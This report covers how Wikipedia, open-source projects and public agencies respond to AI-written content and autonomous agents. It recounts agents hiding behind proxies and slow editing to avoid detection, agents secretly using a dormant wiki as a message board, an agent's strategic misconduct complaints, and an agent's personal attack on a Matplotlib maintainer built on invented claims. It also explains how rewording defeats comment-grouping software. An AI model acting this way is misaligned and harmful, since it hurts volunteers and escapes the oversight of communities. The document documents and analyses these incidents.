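In February 2026, the German-language Wikipedia went further and banned text that language models had written or edited, on discussion pages as well as in articles. Repeat offenders can be blocked permanently. The vote was 208 to 108, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. Some opponents thought such a far-reaching decision should need a two-thirds majority, which the 65.8% in favor narrowly missed.

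English Wikipedia adopted its own ban on 20 March 2026, by 40 votes to 2 according to Quartz. More and more of the reports reaching administrators concerned language models, and editors "were being overwhelmed", as one of them put it in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The revised guideline prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions:

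- Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and adopt some of them after reviewing them, provided the model adds no content of its own.
- Editors may translate articles from other language editions with a model, under a separate guideline.

The first exception originally allowed "refinements", but a week later Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted a version that allowed only "basic copyedits". According to the information page, this means correcting spelling, punctuation and the like, and occasionally splitting a sentence. Editors may still use a model to look for repetition in a long article or suggest an outline, because the ban applies to the text itself.

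The ban also changed what editors have to prove. Previously, someone who wanted to remove AI text had to point to false or unsupported statements in it. According to the information page, editors who are certain or nearly certain that a model wrote the text no longer have to look for specific errors. Under the same guidance, whoever adds or restores the text has to show that it complies, which resembles how uploaded photographs are treated. The page is not a binding rule, however, and it acknowledges that editors very often cannot be certain where a text came from.

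In August 2026 editors also widened speedy deletion. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that the criterion for pages "without human review" now covers "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and relies on additional technical signs. Judging by the new name, an administrator who is sure that an LLM generated a page probably no longer has to work out whether a person reviewed it.

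### The conditions for removal in bulk

Speedy deletion deals with one page at a time, but an account that has used AI for months may have changed hundreds. By early June 2026, Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content allowed editors to undo a series of such changes without reviewing each one. The guideline requires a finding that the contributor has a history of AI use, and sets three conditions, all of which must hold:

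1. The contributor is in one of four situations. An administrator has blocked them, fully or partly, for using AI; they are inactive, with no more than five article edits in the past 30 days; they have disclosed their AI use and agreed to the clean-up; or editors on a noticeboard have reached a consensus that presumptive removal is appropriate.
2. If a block is still active, nobody is appealing or discussing it, and the contributor has had enough time to appeal, usually about a week.
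3. The changes match, in timing and pattern, other edits that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated.

The inactive contributor is the troubling case in this list, because someone who has stopped editing may have admitted nothing and may never see the discussion. The third condition gives that person some protection, since editors still need evidence about the pattern of the person's edits.

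Whoever removes the material should link to a discussion that justifies the removal and invite others to restore what is worth keeping. Whole articles get a little more protection. Editors can nominate an article for deletion this way only if its creator is the only significant contributor. The notice stays up for five days, and then an uninvolved administrator checks the conditions before deleting the article. Anyone can object, but an objector who wants the text back must review all of it and its sources, and take responsibility for it. People who repeatedly restore material that breaks the rules are likely to face sanctions.

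If an account has made 200 such edits and each would take 15 minutes to check, reviewing them all would take 50 hours. Under the guideline, volunteers establish the pattern once and undo the edits. Anyone who wants to keep some of them then does the checking that the contributor skipped.

Strictly speaking, editors can do all this and still assume good faith. None of the conditions requires malice, and a contributor who admits to using AI and helps with the clean-up meets the first one. But editors no longer make the unwritten inference, for these contributors, that a person who means well has probably taken care over the text.

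### Bot approval and slow agents

Wikipedia had rules for software long before it had rules for AI-generated text. Its bot policy requires approval because bots can edit far faster than people, each edit gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can do a lot of damage. The operator, who should be an experienced editor in good standing, describes precisely what the bot will do. A group of technically skilled volunteers usually monitors a short trial before approving the task. The bot gets its own clearly labelled account, and the operator must repair any damage it does. By convention, bots make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval.

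An agent can work much more slowly than that. TomWikiAssist edited at about the pace of a person, and The Wikipedian concluded that nothing in the existing framework was designed to catch this. In a discussion that began in February 2026, some editors replied that the rule on "bot-like editing" already covered agents. That rule treats disruptive edits the same whether a person or a program makes them, but it is aimed at fast or numerous edits, and the edits of an agent that changes eight articles a day are neither.

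The rest of the bot policy does apply to slow agents, including the rule that operators need approval for any bot that edits articles. An agent that writes prose would have little chance of approval, since the policy advises against letting unsupervised bots even correct spelling, which depends on context. But enforcement is weak because it relies on operators coming forward. When they did not, speed and repetition often exposed their bots, but a slow agent that writes something different each time shows neither sign.

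Some operators may not realise that they should disclose their agents. Libera.Chat forbids bots from joining a channel without permission from the people who run it, yet people kept connecting agents to the network, and several wrote to its staff, apparently thinking the policy did not apply to their software. Other operators may be hiding their agents. On 19 March 2026, Wikipedia editors reported an account called HermeneuticMind, which made AI-generated edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic look as if it comes from ordinary homes. An administrator blocked it. Cases like this one, which editors caught, don't show how many others they missed.

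The presumption of good faith is safe only where somebody is around to notice evidence against it, and small wikis have far fewer people to do so. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant German-language programming wiki over about two months, using it as a message board among themselves. The independent researchers who found the agents attributed them to OpenAI. At roughly 250 edits a day, the agents would probably have been spotted quickly by an active community. Volunteers soon found more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

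### Wrong accusations and lost newcomers

Under the new rules, people mistaken for machines face worse consequences. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* warns volunteers not to trust their instincts too much, because even heavy users of language models recognise AI-written articles only about 90% of the time. The share of accusations that are false also depends on how many articles are AI-written. If a volunteer judges both AI-written and human-written articles with 90% accuracy, one accusation in ten would be false when about half the articles are AI-written. If the share is 6%, as in Wiki Education's courses, then out of 1,000 articles the volunteer would correctly flag 54 of the 60 that AI wrote and wrongly flag 94 of the 940 that people wrote, so nearly two-thirds of the accusations would be false.

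Volunteers do better than this in practice if they look mainly at articles that already seem suspicious for another reason, such as citations that lead nowhere. The rules encourage this. The March guideline notes that some people write like a language model, and it requires more than stylistic evidence for sanctions. Presumptive removal requires a pattern across several edits. Software for detecting AI text also makes errors, and Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing advises editors not to rely on such software alone.

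Such safeguards may not prevent unpleasant encounters. A critic in *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion on the website of the forum software Discourse, describes an exchange in which a contributor had to deny four times that they had used AI. The critic also cites reports that several people left the German Wikipedia after what they considered unfair accusations. This is second-hand testimony from an opponent of the rules, so it shows that the harm is possible but not how common it is.

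Newcomers are most at risk from such mistakes because they have no record of good work to point to. Even before chatbots existed, Goldman thought Wikipedia's regulars were too suspicious of newcomers. People who are unsure of their English may use a model to check the grammar of a comment, but advice on appealing blocks warns that administrators are likely to reject an appeal that looks AI-written. A beginner might be blocked for using AI, ask a chatbot to help with the appeal and have it rejected. A week or so later, other editors could be entitled to remove the beginner's contributions in bulk, including the accurate ones. In the earlier calculation, a good edit was worth only the time needed to replace it. If removing it also drives away somebody who would have made hundreds more, *g* is much larger and careful checking becomes worthwhile again.

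### Whether the old rules were enough

Some editors doubt that Wikipedia needed special rules. False statements, invented sources and disruptive editing were already against the rules, whoever or whatever produced them. In the February discussion, one editor pointed out that it makes no practical difference whether an account is an agent or a person pretending to be one. Even the information page states that the ban was not strictly necessary, since editors could have reached the same result by applying the older policies to each text.

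That is right about what the policies forbid, but it leaves out the work of applying them. Under the older policies, somebody has to read each text and find what is wrong with it. The ban and the guideline on presumptive removal let volunteers act on evidence about where the text came from, which saves a lot of work if fluent text really does take much longer to check.

The sceptics' case is stronger when the text is good. An agent that read its sources and summarised them correctly would satisfy the older policies, but the ban would still exclude its work. Barkeep49, an influential editor who supported the ban, told Reporters' Lab that it matters to Wikipedians that people write the content. That reason would still apply if every AI-written sentence were accurate and took no time to check.

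## Civility rules and the right to complain

A civility rule governs how participants treat one another, whereas the presumption of good faith concerns their motives. Moderators enforce civility rules regardless of who is right in the underlying dispute. An editor who calls a colleague an idiot breaks the rule even if the colleague made a factual error, while an editor who slants an article can comply for years by staying polite. Wikipedia has separate policies on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and many open-source software projects have codes of conduct with similar rules.

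Civility rules are worth having because people tend to leave a project where others insult them. But the people who wrote the rules could assume that courtesy takes self-control, which runs out on both sides of a long dispute. They could also assume that a person who files a complaint feels wronged, has spent time collecting evidence and risks scrutiny of their own behaviour. An AI agent can stay courteous and write complaints indefinitely.

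### Winning by staying polite

Suppose that each time a person replies in a heated dispute, there is a 2% chance that they write something a moderator would punish. Over 50 replies, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. For an agent set up by its operator to be courteous, the chance may be close to zero. Moderators who look only at conduct would then be more likely to sanction the person, even if the person is right about the article. Dividing the 50 replies among ten editors would reduce the work for each, but the chance that at least one of them writes something punishable would still be 64%. The 2% figure is invented, and the real risk probably rises as people get more annoyed.

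Each exchange also takes more of a person's time. In the live text conversations reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about 74 seconds to read that many. If they then take 95 seconds to answer, ten rounds take them 28 minutes, while the agent's operator need not be at the computer. An agent can also cite every policy that might apply, and other editors have to look up each one to find out whether it does.

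People were using civility rules in this way long before AI agents existed. "Sealioning" means pretending to want a sincere debate, usually by asking question after question. The name comes from a 2014 webcomic in which a sea lion follows a couple around, politely demanding evidence. On Wikipedia, "civil point-of-view pushing" means promoting a slanted version of an article while remaining courteous. Wikipedia's essay on pearl-clutching describes one form of it, in which an editor feigns an overreaction to a remark and invokes the civility policy. Another Wikipedia essay describes "wikilawyering" as common. The term usually means using a rule for something other than its purpose, which is close to Schneier's definition of a hack.

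People can also use these labels to attack their opponents. In *Of Course The Sea Lion Is Right*, Singal complains that people stretched the idea of harassment to cover even follow-up questions, but only when the other side asked them. The essay on wikilawyering likewise accepts that short, relevant and civil arguments about policy are the best way to settle a disagreement.

Sealioning and pearl-clutching are also hard to apply to agents because the definitions of both terms depend on insincerity. An agent might ask 30 polite questions only because its operator told it to be thorough, but answering them takes just as long as if the intent were to exhaust someone. Moderators would do better to check whether each question takes account of the previous answers, which doesn't require knowing anyone's motives.

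The advantage also depends on people feeling that they have to reply. Volunteers can ignore a message, but an unanswered objection may look like one that nobody could rebut. Courtesy, like the presumption of good faith, helps an agent mainly until editors realise they are dealing with an agent.

### TomWikiAssist's complaint

TomWikiAssist, an AI agent, wrote Wikipedia articles in early 2026. Volunteers who review new articles flagged its writing as AI-generated on 6 March. The Wikipedian dates the agent's first edits to that week, but the agent's blog described weeks of editing. When the volunteers raised the matter, the agent said it ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model, through OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. It also added a disclosure to its user page. An editor then blocked the account.

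Blocked editors can usually still write on their own talk page, where others leave them messages. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the account asked there what the account was for. The agent replied at length a day later and, without being asked, gave the full name of its supposed operator.

After a further confrontation with an editor, it posted a complaint under a heading that included the words "Conduct concerns". The complaint had three parts:

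- Under the civility policy, it objected that an editor had called it a "clanker", a derogatory word for a robot.
- Under the harassment policy, it alleged interference with its ability to take part in the discussion.
- Under the policy on personal attacks, it argued that asking who its operator was amounted to an attack on a private individual.

The block prevented the agent from filing this complaint on the noticeboard where administrators handle them, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file it. Instead, the agent lost access to its talk page as well.

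On its blog, the agent called the block fair but portrayed the editors who had questioned it as hostile, and left out the complaint. 404 Media quoted it as writing, "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply." It also posted about the affair on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Gizmodo reported that the agent's operator called the ban an overreaction and admitted that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. The blog posts may therefore have been partly his idea, and his remark doesn't show who thought of the complaint.

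The complaint failed as an attempt to exploit civility rules, but it showed that an agent could find three policies that roughly fitted its situation and write a formal accusation under each. A blocked human newcomer might have needed days to discover those policies. The Wikipedian judged that the agent had caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia, but the drama still took up volunteers' time.

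### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

A month earlier, another agent had attacked the person who rejected its code. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, had proposed a change to Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python that has about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteer maintainers who decide which code Matplotlib accepts, closed the proposal on 10 February 2026. The project required a human who could show that they understood any new code. Tim Hoffmann, another maintainer, gave the familiar reason in a comment that O'Reilly quotes: agents had made code easier to write but not to review.

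Another reason in this case was that the maintainers had reserved the task for beginners, who would have learned something from doing it. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the task and measuring the possible gain than it would have taken him to write the code.

The agent published a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and linked to it in the discussion of its code. According to his account in the AI Incident Database, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. It attributed the rejection of its code to insecurity and a fear of being replaced, and presented invented details as fact.

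Shambaugh answered patiently in the same discussion. He explained the policy, told the agent how to appeal a decision, and said that whoever had deployed it was responsible for its conduct. He also wrote that personal attacks like these would normally mean an immediate ban, but he would hold off to see how this new situation developed. The agent later apologised and went on submitting code to other projects.

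It is unclear how far a person directed the attack. Activity records on The Shamblog, Shambaugh's blog, show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. The operator came forward anonymously about a week later and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. The operator said they usually answered the agent's reports about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They also shared the file that set the agent's personality, with instructions not to back down when it was right and to "call things out", but not to be an asshole.

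In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had posed as an agent. The operator's story still cannot be verified, and the operator has an obvious motive to play down their part.

The attack did not get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code from anyone. Still, in a follow-up under the same title, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. His estimate is an impression, he was the target of the attack, and commenters are not a representative sample. He had also spent hours that day writing a reply, and noted that refuting a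 claim takes far more work than making one.

Rathbun broke a civility rule rather than using one against anyone, and then received more patience than a human contributor might have. The agent published its attack on its own blog, which Matplotlib's moderators do not control. People often hold back in such places to protect their reputations, but this agent used an invented name, and its operator did not have to give a name even when coming forward.

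### Whom the rule protects

When an agent such as TomWikiAssist complains, moderators have to decide whose interests the civility rule protects. They did not have to decide this when all participants were human, because the same person took part, controlled what they said and could be hurt.

| The rule protects | Is it a breach to call an agent a "clanker"? | Who may complain? | What changes if one operator runs 100 agents? |
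|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Yes, as with an insult to any participant | The agent | There may be 100 complainants |
| The operator | Only if the insult is aimed at the person | The operator, from their own account | There is still one complainant |
| The community | Yes, if it makes discussion worse for the people taking part | Any member, though an agent might alert one | The members may have more alerts to read |

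Protecting the agent would be simpler, because moderators could hear a complaint without first establishing whether a person or an agent had filed it. But people hesitate to file frivolous complaints because doing so may damage their standing, and an agent's operator can avoid that damage by opening another account. According to a comment from Rathbun's account, an operator can do little to correct an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions, but the operator can also switch it off. The account stopped being active on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, at about the time Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

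If the rule protects the operator, the strongest part of TomWikiAssist's complaint concerns identity. Wikipedia strictly enforces a rule against revealing who users are, and an operator can be harmed if strangers track them down. The agent had volunteered a name itself, which weakens the complaint, although the operator may not have agreed to that. An operator would have to complain personally and would then face questions about the unapproved edits. This gives operators a reason to complain only when they have a good case, but it gives little protection to an operator who refuses to come forward.

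A civility rule meant to protect the community could still cover insults to agents. Editors often misjudge which accounts are agents, so the next one called a clanker may belong to a person who writes stiff, formal English. Newcomers who read the insults may also decide that the project is unpleasant. Under such a rule, an uninvolved editor could have dealt with the insult in TomWikiAssist's complaint and ignored the rest, but nobody would have been obliged to. The drawback is that members judge complaints about themselves and may dismiss a justified one because an agent made it.

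This last answer seems best, because moderators can deal with abuse without letting an operator gain another complainant with each agent it runs. Some software projects have adopted rules consistent with it. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* forbids agents from interacting directly with the project, including by commenting, but lets people use AI to translate or proofread their own comments. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, another Python library, tells contributors not to generate comments automatically, also with an exception for translation. Amsterdam's *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans*, a change to a smaller project's code of conduct in response to the Matplotlib affair, requires all participation to be "human-directed and accountable". Such rules bar agents from filing complaints but still let a person who uses AI assistance complain about being insulted.

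### What experiments on persuasion have measured

The case that agents can exploit civility rules rests on a few incidents. TomWikiAssist's complaint failed, and Rathbun's attack broke the rules. There seem to be no figures on how often agents file complaints or win disputes by wearing people down, but researchers have measured how well AI changes people's minds in an argument.

Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Some people talked to an AI system that tried to persuade them, some to a human persuader, and a control group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours each. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more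 than the debaters did.

The advantage came from speed and length. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted AI made about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. An agent that argues at a human pace to avoid notice would probably lose much of this advantage.

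Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. But a dispute over a Wikipedia article may be settled within days, so a temporary change of mind could be enough. Experienced editors, however, can look up the sources and ask other editors for help, which the participants in a 14-minute chat were not set up to do.

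In real life people can also avoid the argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open argument.

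A wiki's discussion page partly removes that protection, because an editor who wants to keep a paragraph has to argue with whoever wants to delete it. The open conversation may therefore be the better comparison. But it still measures whether people change their minds, and an editor worn down by a polite agent might give up without being convinced.

Disclosing that an agent is an AI may not put people on their guard either. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant talked to a language model, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and they were persuaded more. Editors who argued less with an agent would save time, but they might also accept more of its arguments. However, the participants discussed matters such as the best time of day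 to exercise, and people who have defended an article for years may be harder to persuade.

There is less evidence from the real world than from experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong results in studies have not carried over. That might mean that AI persuasion rarely works outside studies, or that nobody notices when it does.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

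Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments as part of a study of persuasion, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Some posed as a trauma counsellor, a survivor of sexual assault or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

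The forum had a rule against AI-generated comments. The moderators learned of the experiment from an email the researchers sent them, and told the forum's users in April 2025. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes the email, in which the researchers admitted breaking the rule and apologised, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the researchers also said that a university ethics committee had approved the work, and that it could help forums protect users from malicious AI.

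The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the accounts had lied about who they were. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they filed a complaint with the university and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its users. A civility rule would have been little help to them, because an account that falsely claims to belong to a survivor of assault can still post polite comments.

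Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university described the approval in more qualified terms than the researchers had. A university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. The researchers decided not to publish their results, so there is no published estimate of how many people's minds the comments changed.

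## The duty to consider every public comment

A US federal agency must consider any relevant matter in the comments it receives on a proposed rule, even if it suspects that software wrote them. Reddit, by contrast, could ban the accounts behind the Zurich experiment once it learned that AI had written their comments.

### What makes a comment significant

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to consider relevant matter in public comments, but the duty to answer significant comments comes mainly from the courts. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington said that a comment is significant if it raises a point relevant to the agency's decision and if accepting it would require a change to the proposed rule.

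Suppose an agency proposes that brokers report every sale within 30 days. If a single small broker comments that banks take 45 days to send the necessary figures, the agency has to change the deadline or explain why it is keeping it. A comment that only says "I oppose this rule" gives the agency nothing to answer, and 50,000 more like it would not add to the agency's legal duties. The agency may adopt a rule that most commenters opposed. In GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), IRS officials say that their legal obligations stay the same however many comments arrive.

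Agencies have a practical reason to read comments carefully, because an unanswered one can become the basis of a lawsuit. Experts GAO interviewed thought notice-and-comment made tax rules easier to defend in court. GAO also heard concerns that some commenters write to preserve arguments for litigation rather than to improve the rule. An official who skips a letter because it looks like the others might miss a new fact.

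### The net neutrality docket

The best-known example of how little the number of comments matters in law is from 2017, when the FCC received 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules. The rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. *Fake Comments* (2021), a report by New York's attorney general, concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, submitted under invented or stolen names. A campaign for the repeal, funded by broadband companies, had produced 8.5 million of them in the names of real people. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal had used software to send another 7.7 million under invented names.

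The commission voted three to two, along party lines, to repeal the rules. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the Washington appeals court upheld most of the repeal but sent part of it back because the commission had not properly considered the effects on public safety. Santa Clara County in California was among the commenters who had raised that concern, and a few specific filings like these influenced the ruling in a way that millions of fake letters could not.

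The docket also contains an early attempt to make mass letters look different from one another. In *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* (2017), the data scientist Jeff Kao found 1.3 million comments that someone had apparently assembled from interchangeable phrases, much like a form letter with blanks. A letter with ten blanks and four phrases that fit each one has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, versions, and a search for exact copies would treat every version as a separate comment. Kao could find the pattern because the blanks always came in the same order and the phrases kept recurring.

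### How rewording defeats grouping

Agencies usually deal with mass letters by grouping them. The procedure has three steps:

1. Software compares the comments and puts copies and near-copies together.
2. Officials read one letter from each group, along with anything that individual senders added.
3. The agency answers each significant point once in the final rule, however many people raised it.

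Software commonly finds near-copies by breaking each text into overlapping sequences of, say, three words. It then divides the number of sequences that two texts share by the total number of distinct sequences across the two. If the result is above some threshold, such as 80%, the software treats the texts as versions of the same letter.

The sentence "This rule would raise the price of a new water heater for families in my county" has 16 words and therefore 14 three-word sequences. The table compares it with four other sentences.

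| The other sentence | Shared sequences | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 14 of 14 | 100% |
| The same, with "town" instead of "county" | 13 of 15 | 87% |
| The same, with "people" instead of "families" | 11 of 17 | 65% |
| "Households here would pay more to replace a water heater if you adopt this proposal." | 0 of 27 | 0% |

A small change reduces the overlap less in a longer text. Changing one word in the middle of a 200-word letter still leaves an overlap of 97%, so the software easily recognises the template. But the last sentence in the table makes almost the same point as the original and shares no sequence with it. A language model can write thousands of such versions, and their phrases need not follow a fixed order, unlike those in the net neutrality letters.

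Almost all the extra work is in the second step, reading the comments. Suppose 30,000 comments arrive and officials need two minutes to read each one. If nine in ten are copies of a few templates, officials have about 3,000 different texts to read, which takes about 100 hours. If all 30,000 are worded differently, reading them takes 1,000 hours. Answering takes about as long in both cases, because the final rule needs only one reply to each point.

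Software that groups comments by meaning could recover much of this saving. But the agency would have to be confident that the software had not put the broker's 45-day problem in a group labelled "opposes the deadline". IRS officials told GAO that they would first need to assess whether AI analysis of comments satisfied the Administrative Procedure Act.

Identifying which comments came from AI would not reduce the reading either, because the IRS considers itself bound to address unique comments regardless of who or what wrote them. This is reasonable because a comment written by AI can still contain accurate and relevant information. For example, the banks would still take 45 days if the small broker had asked a chatbot to write the letter.

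### Two large dockets at the IRS

Most tax rules attract few public comments. GAO randomly selected ten proposals from 2017 to early 2026, and half had drawn 11 comments or fewer. The most any of the ten drew was 11,050. By comparison, the digital-assets proposal drew 44,821 comments and the clean-hydrogen proposal drew 29,989.

The hydrogen campaign used templates, an old problem that agencies can solve by grouping similar comments. AI came up only in the digital assets docket, where some commenters complained that people had "spammed" the agency with AI-written submissions and that their own concerns would be harder to hear as a result. Nobody knows how many of the 44,821 comments AI wrote, because the IRS has no way to identify them.

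The agency owns software that finds duplicate and near-duplicate comments. It bought the software for litigation, and officials said they had used it on the comments for only about five proposed rules. They sometimes find it slower than reading by hand, because someone has to upload the comments and set up accounts. On the digital-assets docket, it helped officials find duplicates and sort comments by how closely they addressed the proposal. So even the docket with known AI use was repetitive enough to make grouping worthwhile.

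The officials said the volume hardly affected their timetable, which is plausible. The IRS proposed the digital-assets rule in August 2023 and issued it in two parts, 11 and 16 months later. The hydrogen rule took 13 months. The 1,000 hours of reading estimated above would take six people about a month, which an agency can absorb in a project that lasts more than a year. But the officials said only that they had enough staff "at the time", so it is unclear how they would manage several such dockets at once.

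GAO was more concerned about preparation. The IRS handbook on writing regulations does not cover mass campaigns or AI, and the agency has no definition of a mass comment. GAO recommended that the IRS set out how to identify, document and handle mass comments, including AI-written ones. Treasury, which oversees the IRS, rejected the recommendation, saying that its existing guidelines reflect long experience with mass comments and are deliberately flexible. GAO stood by its recommendation.

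Treasury's position is reasonable for the past, because its officials finished both rules without a special policy, but it is weaker as a plan, partly because the standard advice does not fit AI text. The Administrative Conference recommends posting one representative example of a set of identical comments and flagging comments that software generated. The first measure works only if the comments are identical, and the second only if someone can tell that software wrote them. If the IRS at least recorded how many comments its staff judged to be rewordings of the same point, it could see whether the problem was growing.

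### When officials count the letters

The IRS's experience supports the objection that a flood of AI comments should be harmless if comments are not votes. On this view, an agency reads the comments, answers the 20 points that matter and ignores how many comments it received.

This may be roughly true of an agency with career staff, a long timetable and courts that review its reasoning. But many other public bodies also invite comments, and elected politicians often make the final decision. They have good reason to care how many of their voters are angry. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, explains in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that the effort of commenting used to help officials judge what people cared about. He asks how a mayor can know what matters to the public if AI reduces that effort to nothing.

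Some procedures also depend on how many people object. English councils have to decide planning applications on grounds such as traffic or loss of daylight, so a hundred objections that raise no such ground should carry no more weight than one. But many councils have used the number of objections to decide whether an application goes to a committee of elected councillors instead of an official. Planning Magazine describes a British AI service that automatically submits a person's objection to every housing project under review. If a council's threshold were ten objections, ten residents using such a service could send every housing application in the area to committee without breaking any rule. The council would then lose the time it meant to save by leaving routine cases to officials.

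### The emails to the South Coast air district

The best-documented case of mass comments reaching an elected body involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in southern California. The federal Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the district because it is a regional body. Its 13 board members include county supervisors and other local politicians.

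In June 2025 the board considered two rules that would have moved the region from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Manufacturers would have had to ensure that heat pumps made up 30% of their sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and to pay a fee of $50 to $500 on gas appliances. Residents could still have bought gas heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new asthma cases.

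More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules arrived before the vote. Items on the board's agenda usually draw fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5 on 6 June and sent them back to a committee.

Public records later showed that the emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026, identified the organiser as Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra owns the Southern California Gas Company, which publicly opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

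The organisers had already described their work with some pride in a sponsored interview, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Klink said the aim was to generate "real emails from real voters" quickly. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region, which would be about one email for every 25 people contacted. When the district amended the rules halfway through, its staff pointed out that the emails concerned the old version, so the campaign started again and produced three times as many.

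### What the district's check can establish

The emails made the district's staff suspicious. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several messages that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick address. The staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders to ask whether they knew about the messages, as Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. Of the five who replied, two confirmed they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it.

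Five replies are too few to establish that 60% of the emails were false. If all 167 people who did not answer had sent their emails, 3 of the 172 would be false, or less than 2%. If none of them had, the figure would be 99%. People who had just discovered an email sent in their name may also have been keener to reply than people who remembered clicking a button to send one. The district said that it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

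Still, three denials are hard to reconcile with a campaign that sent only real emails from real voters. Even at the lowest possible rate, if the 172 people were typical, some 350 of the 20,000 messages would have been sent without the named person's knowledge. If investigators telephoned a random sample of 400 supposed senders and most of them answered, they could estimate the true share of such messages to within about five percentage points.

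Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Twenty-two state and local officials joined the call in March, according to *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club press release published by CleanTechnica. The Sierra Club had supported the rules. Takemura reported that no formal investigation had begun by mid-March.

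### What AI did in the campaign

There is little evidence that the comments were AI-generated, although headlines described them that way. The Los Angeles Times noted that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger later denied to both the newspaper and Takemura that CiviClick had used AI for this campaign, but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The district examined the language and metadata of the emails and found them suspect, but did not conclude that AI had written them.

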